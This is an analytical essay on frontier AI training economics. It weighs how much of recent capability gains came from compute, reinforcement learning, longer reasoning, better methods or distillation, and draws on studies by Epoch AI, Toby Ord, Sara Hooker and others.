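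Compute probably explains only part of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-4. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 0.034. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 0.149 below GPT-4's. Even if each further tenfold increase had lowered the loss by as much as the first, achieving this through scale alone would have taken more than 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 47 times GPT-4's compute. Unless GPT-6.2 Astra used vastly more than that, most of the fall in loss came from better methods and data.

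Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the curve as proof that pretraining still improves models, but wants to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the gains came from more compute or from better training. Raschka notes that developers adjust, among other things, the share of code in the training text, and more code would lower the loss on a test made of code.

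The curve itself is also open to some doubt. The test sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but he points out that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. The yardstick of 0.034 could be inaccurate for the same reason.

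According to overfeed.news, Pachocki said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These thresholds are hard to use for budgeting because the relationship between loss and capability isn't stable. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much as the decline in loss.

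### Anthropic at the frontier with smaller runs

Anthropic's models had a similar jump. Their loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic measures loss on a different scale from OpenAI. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a "large increase in capabilities", which led the company to restrict the model to a limited set of partners. Claude Fable 5 followed in June with the same loss.

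In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training (about $220 million at Grok 4's price), and many considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that some of these models had pushed the frontier forward, and that many outsiders had overestimated the size of Anthropic's runs. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread.

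"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the same thread, thinks the Fable and Mythos models probably used more, and guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, which would cost around $660 million. Such guesses can be far off, since Nesov had given the same figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models until McCandlish's statement implied that some of them had used less than a third of it.

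Even by Nesov's guess, Fable 5 used about a third of GPT-6 Astra's compute, yet the two families score nearly the same. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but that gap may mean little because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the public ones. Opus 5.5, from a line of smaller models than Fable, scored 177.4 in September, well above Fable 5's 169.9 three months earlier.

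Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published these figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as part of a debate about how to limit AI development. One aim was to show that limits on training compute or loss would miss important gains, which gives Anthropic a reason to stress its methods. But McCandlish admitted that publishing the compute figures has a competitive downside, and the lower regulatory threshold that Anthropic favours, 10²⁵ FLOP, would probably cover more of its own models.

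According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. If that is right, a developer can need tens of billions of dollars even though no final run costs nearly that much.

Anthropic, too, may return to larger runs. It postponed pretraining its next model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $3.3 billion at Grok 4's price per FLOP.

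Google had published no comparable loss figures by early December 2026, although Mowshowitz called on it to do so. Without those or a training compute figure, Gemini 4's good results are not evidence for or against scale.

### Why the record is weak evidence

Only about half a dozen very large runs exist, and a different group made different choices in each. Developers also tend to scale up when they think their methods are ready, which makes scale look more effective than it is. But a company that is behind on methods may spend heavily to catch up, which makes scale look less effective.

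About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly from their benchmark scores, so those estimates are not independent evidence that scores rise with compute.

It is unclear which compute to count toward a model's total. When a developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one. A model that looks cheap may owe much of its ability to an expensive one.

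Capability gains are hard to attribute to a single cause, mainly because developers change several things at once. When reasoning models appeared in late 2024, developers increased reinforcement learning, had models produce long chains of reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer, all within a few months. Epoch AI sees an acceleration in capabilities around that time on three of four measures but can't attribute it to any one of these changes.

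A clean test would train two models with different amounts of compute but the same design, method of splitting text into tokens, data mix and quality, and training schedule. The larger model would need more text, so the quantity of data would also differ. Both models would then go through the same reinforcement learning and get the same amount of compute per answer in the final tests.

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic trained models with one recipe at four levels of compute, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The error on held-out code fell with each increase in compute, from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. Magic also matched a leading open-weight model from DeepSeek with about a fiftieth of the compute, so when comparing two companies' models, it is easy to mistake the effect of a better recipe for that of a bigger run. But Magic's largest run cost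 around $4 million and was about 900 times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's. The figures also measure prediction error before any reinforcement learning.

OpenAI could train a second Astra with a tenth of the compute and put both models through the same tests. By the same pricing, the smaller run would cost about $200 million, or 0.4% of what the company expects to spend on compute in 2026. Comparing the results would show how much capability the other $1.9 billion had bought. To find out whether that money was necessary, OpenAI would also have to give it to a separate research team and see whether they could bring the smaller model up to the larger one's level by the same date.

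## Spending on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning

If OpenAI trained a smaller version of Astra, it could spend the savings on giving that model more reinforcement learning (RL) or on letting it do more computing each time someone used it. Neither would affect the model's pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute".

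### How the training makes longer reasoning useful

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical training cycle for mathematics problems:

1. Some of the chips run the model on 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each. In every attempt, the model writes up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then an answer.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
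3. The software subtracts the average reward for the problem from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. Other chips adjust the model to make the tokens in positive attempts more likely and those in negative attempts less likely. The cycle then starts again with the updated model.

The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt gets a zero in step 3. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. The method also yields little information for the amount of computing it uses. In pretraining the model gets a correction on every token, but here it gets a single verdict of right or wrong on an attempt that is thousands of tokens long.

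The program checks only the final answer, so the training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to right answers. That includes breaking a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and trying another approach, all of which take tokens. After enough of this training, a model can make good use of a response many times longer than before.

A longer answer costs more each time the model produces one. The model does a full round of calculation for every token it writes, so ten times as many tokens cost roughly ten times as much. A developer can also spend more per task by taking a vote among many answers or by running several copies of the model together.

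If a model can make good use of more tokens per attempt than it had during training, a customer with a hard enough problem can buy performance beyond anything the developer paid for in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 probably could not do this. If such a model trained on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens, a million tokens would not help it. Tillman believes developers have started to overcome this limit within the past year, though perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can rarely check whether they have, because developers don't publish how much computing each training task used.

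### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how results improve with reinforcement-learning compute. For a fixed model and set of problems, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of compute, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, increasing compute tenfold from the halfway point adds another 41% of the possible gain, and the next tenfold increase adds only 8%.

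The ceiling depends on the training method. Calculating the model's output probabilities at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, which extra compute alone could not have done. Some methods that looked better in small tests turned out worse at larger budgets. With a stable method, though, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the result at 100,000. Developers can therefore plan this spending to some extent, as they do for pretraining, at least for one model and one kind of problem.

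Spending on reinforcement learning was very small at first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours of it, which is 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute and would cost about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, who had argued that scaling pretraining gives poor returns, examined reasoning models in October 2025, first estimating how much of their improvement came from longer answers. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using reasoning, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet, which Ord took to be the model Anthropic had started from. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell. Ord treated that distance as the gain at equal length and credited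 the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the newer model could use reasoning up to 30 times as long, which costs up to 30 times as much per question.

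Reinforcement learning was a cause of the whole gain, including the 82% attributed to longer reasoning, because the older model could not have used the extra length without that training. The 82% is the part of the gain that customers have to pay for again with each question. The figure comes from one pair of models from one company.

Ord's second estimate compares the returns to spending on reinforcement learning and on inference. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning thus added roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about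 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

In Ord's illustration, an early tenfold increase in reinforcement learning might raise the total cost of training only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. If so, ten times more reinforcement learning would have raised Grok 4's training cost from $1.1 billion to about $6 billion. If the chips ran at 10% utilisation during reinforcement learning, as they may well have done, the new total would be nearer $15 billion.

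Ord also estimated that repeating a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from half of Grok 4's cost, that would be some $550 trillion. Ord concluded that one more cheap tenfold increase was left, and later said that progress should slow noticeably from 2027.

It is too early to test that forecast, but progress didn't slow in 2026, when METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Ord had also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen much faster than before.

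### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough reasoning, more inference often seems to be a cheaper way to raise the score than more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also enables models to do new tasks largely by letting them work for longer, and many of those tasks need more steps anyway.

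The reply's first objection is that the figure of 10,000 rests on very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. The estimate is very sensitive to small differences in slope, and falls from 10,000 to about 4,000 if one uses the rounded scores above instead of a slope of exactly one half.

Better methods can also make the line steeper. Epoch AI notes that the recipe Khatri and colleagues recommend improved scores more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older, widely used one. If OpenAI doubled the slope on its own chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning would raise scores as much as 100 times more inference, closing the gap Ord described. Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI, so this is only a possibility. But OpenAI had little reason to economise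 on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of total costs, so its early charts probably understate what the method can do.

The other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At a 10-fold annual fall, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it could cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, since small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on them and tend to be more brittle on other tasks.

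The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Ord mostly describes the price of a new capability when it first appears, while Epoch AI describes how that price changes afterwards. A company that wants to lead pays the initial price for every new capability.

### Paying for the reasoning once

A developer can also turn long reasoning into training data. It has a strong model work through many problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains a second model on them. The second model may be smaller, or it may learn to reach the answer in fewer steps.

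Suppose a task costs $5 with long reasoning, and the developer spends $500,000 on 100,000 worked solutions. If a model retrained on them can do the task for $0.50, the developer saves $4.50 per use and recovers the cost of the solutions after about 111,000 uses. Retraining would add to the cost, but a popular product could pass 111,000 uses within hours.

If the retrained model is also better than the old one, the developer can repeat the process, using each model to produce training data for the next. Ord has described this possibility too. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way, by training on the results of its own searches. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found only circumstantial evidence that AI companies do the same with language models. The evidence is that models have become smaller relative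 to the amount of text they train on and much cheaper to run, so producing good reasoning in bulk costs far less than it did.

The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Elsewhere, people or other models have to judge which attempts are worth copying, and the model learns mistakes when they judge wrongly. The objection to Ord is therefore strong for common, checkable tasks and weaker for rare or open-ended ones.

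### One law for both stages of training

A developer with a fixed training budget has to decide how to split it between pretraining and post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formula that covers both stages. The study used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between people, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In reinforcement learning, the models solved chess puzzles and got a reward only if every move was right. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, Shen and colleagues fitted this law:

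R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

- R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt.
- C is the reinforcement-learning compute in FLOP.
- f(L) is the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. It rises as the pretraining loss L falls.
- g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. It grows with the number of parameters N and, more strongly, with the number of pretraining tokens T.

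Pretraining therefore helps through both terms of this law, so a developer that skimped on it and hoped to make up for it later would do worse on both.

Shen and colleagues then used the law to compare about 400 ways of splitting each of 260 budgets. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Predicted scores barely change near the best split, so the exact share matters little. The best share still rose with budget when they varied their assumptions.

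Reinforcement learning did less to raise the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised that chance further. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced moves the models already tended to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made models choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

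The pattern might carry over to a frontier model, but the percentages probably don't. The law covers budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 500,000 times that. When Shen and colleagues left out the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their scores from the smaller ones, the error was about three times as large as for the other sizes, even though the omitted models were only 3.4 times the size of the next largest. Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the split. Extra training data reduced the loss much faster than it does for ordinary text, and every puzzle had a single correct solution.

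In a test on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, lower pretraining loss again went with higher final scores, and more pretraining text again went with faster gains. The test did not establish the best share of training compute to spend on reinforcement learning. Extending the chess trend to a trillion parameters would give about 50%, close to what xAI's presentation implied for Grok 4, though that may well be a coincidence.

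These shares also measure computation, not money. A training stage that used 28% of the FLOP at 10% utilisation would take about 49% of the spending if pretraining ran at 25%. Both rates are within the ranges that Epoch AI uses. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who runs Trillium Labs, says that post-training is moving out of reach of smaller research groups for lack of resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

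### A charge on every use

Longer reasoning shifts part of the cost of a capability from a one-time expense before release to a charge for each use. In December 2025, Ord estimated that charge in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of cost against task length. The estimates are in dollars per hour that a task would take a human. For comparison, METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour.

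| Model | On shorter tasks | Near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |

GPT-5's limit was then about two hours. At $120 an hour, an attempt at a two-hour task cost $240, the same as an engineer. But it failed half the time, so each success cost $480 on average, not counting the cost of finding and fixing the failures. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, and all three models are now old. The estimates are therefore better evidence that costs rise steeply near a model's limit than of what any current model costs.

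A developer can lower its inference bill by spending more on training. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA Diamond and found that those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the performance that models trained with ten times the compute reached with 111,300, about 14 times as many. If a developer trained a model for $100 million instead of $1 billion and made up the difference with longer answers at the same price per token, it would save $900 million once, but its inference bill would be 14 times as large. The extra inference spending would exceed the saving if the better-trained model's inference bill would have been more than about $70 million. Even if the smaller model's tokens cost a third as much, that threshold would be only about $250 million, and Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference for customers in 2025. Longer answers also can't always make up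 for less training, because Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens.

A large number of users can justify a larger training budget, though not always a larger model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows that when developers expect to generate many answers per question, the best use of a training budget is to train a smaller model on more data. Developers pay for the extra training once, then save money on every answer because the model is smaller.

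Some capabilities need only a few expensive uses. A mathematical proof only has to be found once, so a developer might reasonably spend a million dollars of inference on one. Offering the same depth of reasoning to everyone is much harder to afford. If a new method had required ten times the computing for every answer, Anthropic's 2025 inference bill would have been $27 billion, more than six times what it spent that year on R&D compute. A company facing such a bill could afford to build the model but would have to ration it, charge much more for it, or wait for the cost to fall. A shortage of chips could force it to ration the model even if customers were willing to pay.

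## Reaching the same capability for less money

An AI capability that is very expensive when it first appears usually becomes cheap within a couple of years. In December 2024, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute. By mid-2026, an answer that had cost 30 cents at the start of 2025 cost a small fraction of a cent. Critics of large budgets conclude that a company asking for tens of billions of dollars is mostly paying to be early, and that better methods would give it the same capability for far less.

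### What better methods save each year

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. "Method" here includes the choice of training text as well as the model's design.

The saving is hard to measure because developers usually improve their methods and buy more compute at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two with a simple formula:

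C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability score, combined from many benchmarks, and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute for a fixed method, and b represents the method's quality.

Three generations of Meta's Llama models provide an estimate of k, the rate at which scores rise with the logarithm of compute. Within a generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same method, so differences in score come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Using that value for other models gives b, the part of their scores attributed to methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

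The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on which Llama generation the estimate is based on. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found a slower rate. It covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli pooled that estimate with three others and gave half the weight to one based on the cost of running open-weight models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead retrained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the savings to larger ones.

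| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | none given |
| Cost of running open-weight models, cited by Tadepalli | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

These differences greatly affect a budget. If hardware improvements also multiply computation per dollar by 1.3 each year, about the rate Tadepalli cites, matching Grok 4's $1.1 billion training run two years later would cost about $100 million at the pooled estimate. At the ends of the pooled range, it would cost $280 million or $11 million.

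### The price of a given score

The price of using AI has fallen faster than any of these estimates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work at Epoch AI that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

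In January 2025, scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

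Other ways of measuring prices give much smaller declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares list prices while holding capability, speed and a few other features constant, and finds a fall of 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Nearly all of the fall comes from new models entering the market, since developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. In the September version of *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), quality-adjusted prices only halved in a year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. That estimate changes a lot when benchmarks that models may have seen in training are left out.

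The gap probably exists because Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that can reach a score, while a price index averages over everything on sale. Someone who switches to the cheapest such model every few months gets roughly the 13-fold fall, but most customers don't. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold on some measures.

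None of these figures is the price of building a model. Tadepalli notes that raw price falls also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. By one estimate Tadepalli cites, every tenfold saving on inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. So large training budgets paid for some of the price falls that critics present as an alternative to such budgets.

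### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It put the training cost at $5.576 million in its technical report, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

The same report states that the sum covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The sum also excludes salaries, so it is the cost of the final training run alone. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research computing. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing to develop V3. It also needed access to the hardware, and the research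 firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion.

DeepSeek paid an ordinary price per operation to train V3. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $7 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP.

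DeepSeek-V3 was impressively good for a model trained with so few operations. But GPT-4, which used six times as much compute, had come out 21 months earlier. A sixfold saving in 21 months is 2.8-fold a year, or somewhat more because V3 was the better model. A very competent developer keeping up with the ordinary trend in methods would have achieved roughly the same saving.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The company later reported in *Nature* that this additional training cost $294,000. A developer starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3, though people sometimes quote the $294,000 as the price of R1.

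On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. Yet the $5.6 million figure had already been public for a month, and chip purchases didn't shrink.

In an essay that month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down a cheap rival. Still, if his figure for Sonnet is right, the fair comparison for V3's $5.6 million is perhaps $30 million, not the billions that American companies were spending on everything.

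DeepSeek itself has not argued that compute is unimportant. By the time it released V3.2 in December 2025, it had raised its spending on reinforcement learning to more than a tenth of the cost of pretraining. It also acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and it planned to scale up pretraining. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from its promotional launch level in August 2026, after the model had become popular. The launch price was therefore a poor guide to the cost of providing the model.

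### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models show how far cheap AI trails the best. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best larger open-weight models trailed by only about three months on average on its capabilities index.

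Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Per task passed, Ergo is still between seven and eight times cheaper. But it fails more than twice as often, which matters if a person has to find and fix the failures. Working out how many months Ergo trails closed models would require knowing when one of them first scored 65% on the same test.

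Ergo isn't the strongest open model either, since China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. The French company Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October.

A model that is cheap to use may still come from a developer with a lot of money. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of computing, so Ergo's price doesn't show what a small company could build. Chinese developers are a better test, because their hardware is more limited. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest by November 2026. Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close behind the frontier.

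Leading developers also benefit from falling costs, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten them less than it seems. The 725-fold fall in cost on GPQA Diamond, for example, was between an earlier OpenAI model and a later one.

### Hooker's case against scale

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes the most general argument against large budgets. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that it is not, and that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. It attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions, letting them look things up, or having them reason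 step by step.

Hooker's best-known examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on Hooker's essay, notes that these examples fit a broader trend, which Hooker found in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

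The examples are sound, but they compare parameters, and a budget pays for compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than usual for its size, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the same rule of six operations per parameter for each token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. Falcon therefore has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, so Llama-3 8B probably used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM.

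A fivefold saving in the seven months between Falcon and Llama 3 is still large. But neither Falcon nor BLOOM led the field when it came out, so they were easier to beat than GPT-4 would have been. Meta also had one of the largest computing budgets of any developer. Hooker's examples therefore refute the idea that more parameters always make a better model, but they are weaker evidence that a small budget can beat a large one.

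Hooker's point about cheap techniques has held up better. Reasoning training, then inexpensive, was enough to put OpenAI's o1 above GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

### What followers get from leaders

A follower starts with information that the leader had to pay for. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI had kept o1's training method largely secret, but the preview showed that a model trained to reason at length did much better at mathematics. DeepSeek therefore knew that the approach worked before spending money on it, and could skip some alternatives that a leader would have had to test.

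Some followers also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) retrained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked solutions generated by one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 a chip-hour. The retrained model beat the preview of o1 on competition mathematics.

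Getting that result for $14 was possible only because two expensive models already existed. The example shows that passing on an existing capability can cost little, at least in a field with clear right answers.

Leading developers complain that rivals distill their models without permission. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek later said that V3's training text came from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusers want protection from cheaper competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of any model's ability came from such data.

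Distillation has limits. Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well their developers distil them. A distilled model can also learn only what its teacher can do, unless its developer adds something new, such as further reinforcement learning.

### Savings that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found in tests that the largest savings from better methods grew with the size of the training run. Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress usually assume instead that a better method gives everyone the same saving.

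They compared the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, with its main predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to the scale of 2023, they estimated that an LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as an early transformer. Dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text, as the Chinchilla work recommended, reduced the compute needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7.

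Most other improvements were small and didn't depend on scale. Their savings also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the changes since the LSTM one at a time, the individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

By one estimate, methods became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 (2.1-fold a year) for a developer training at the 2023 scale, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient (1.3-fold a year) for one training a tiny model.

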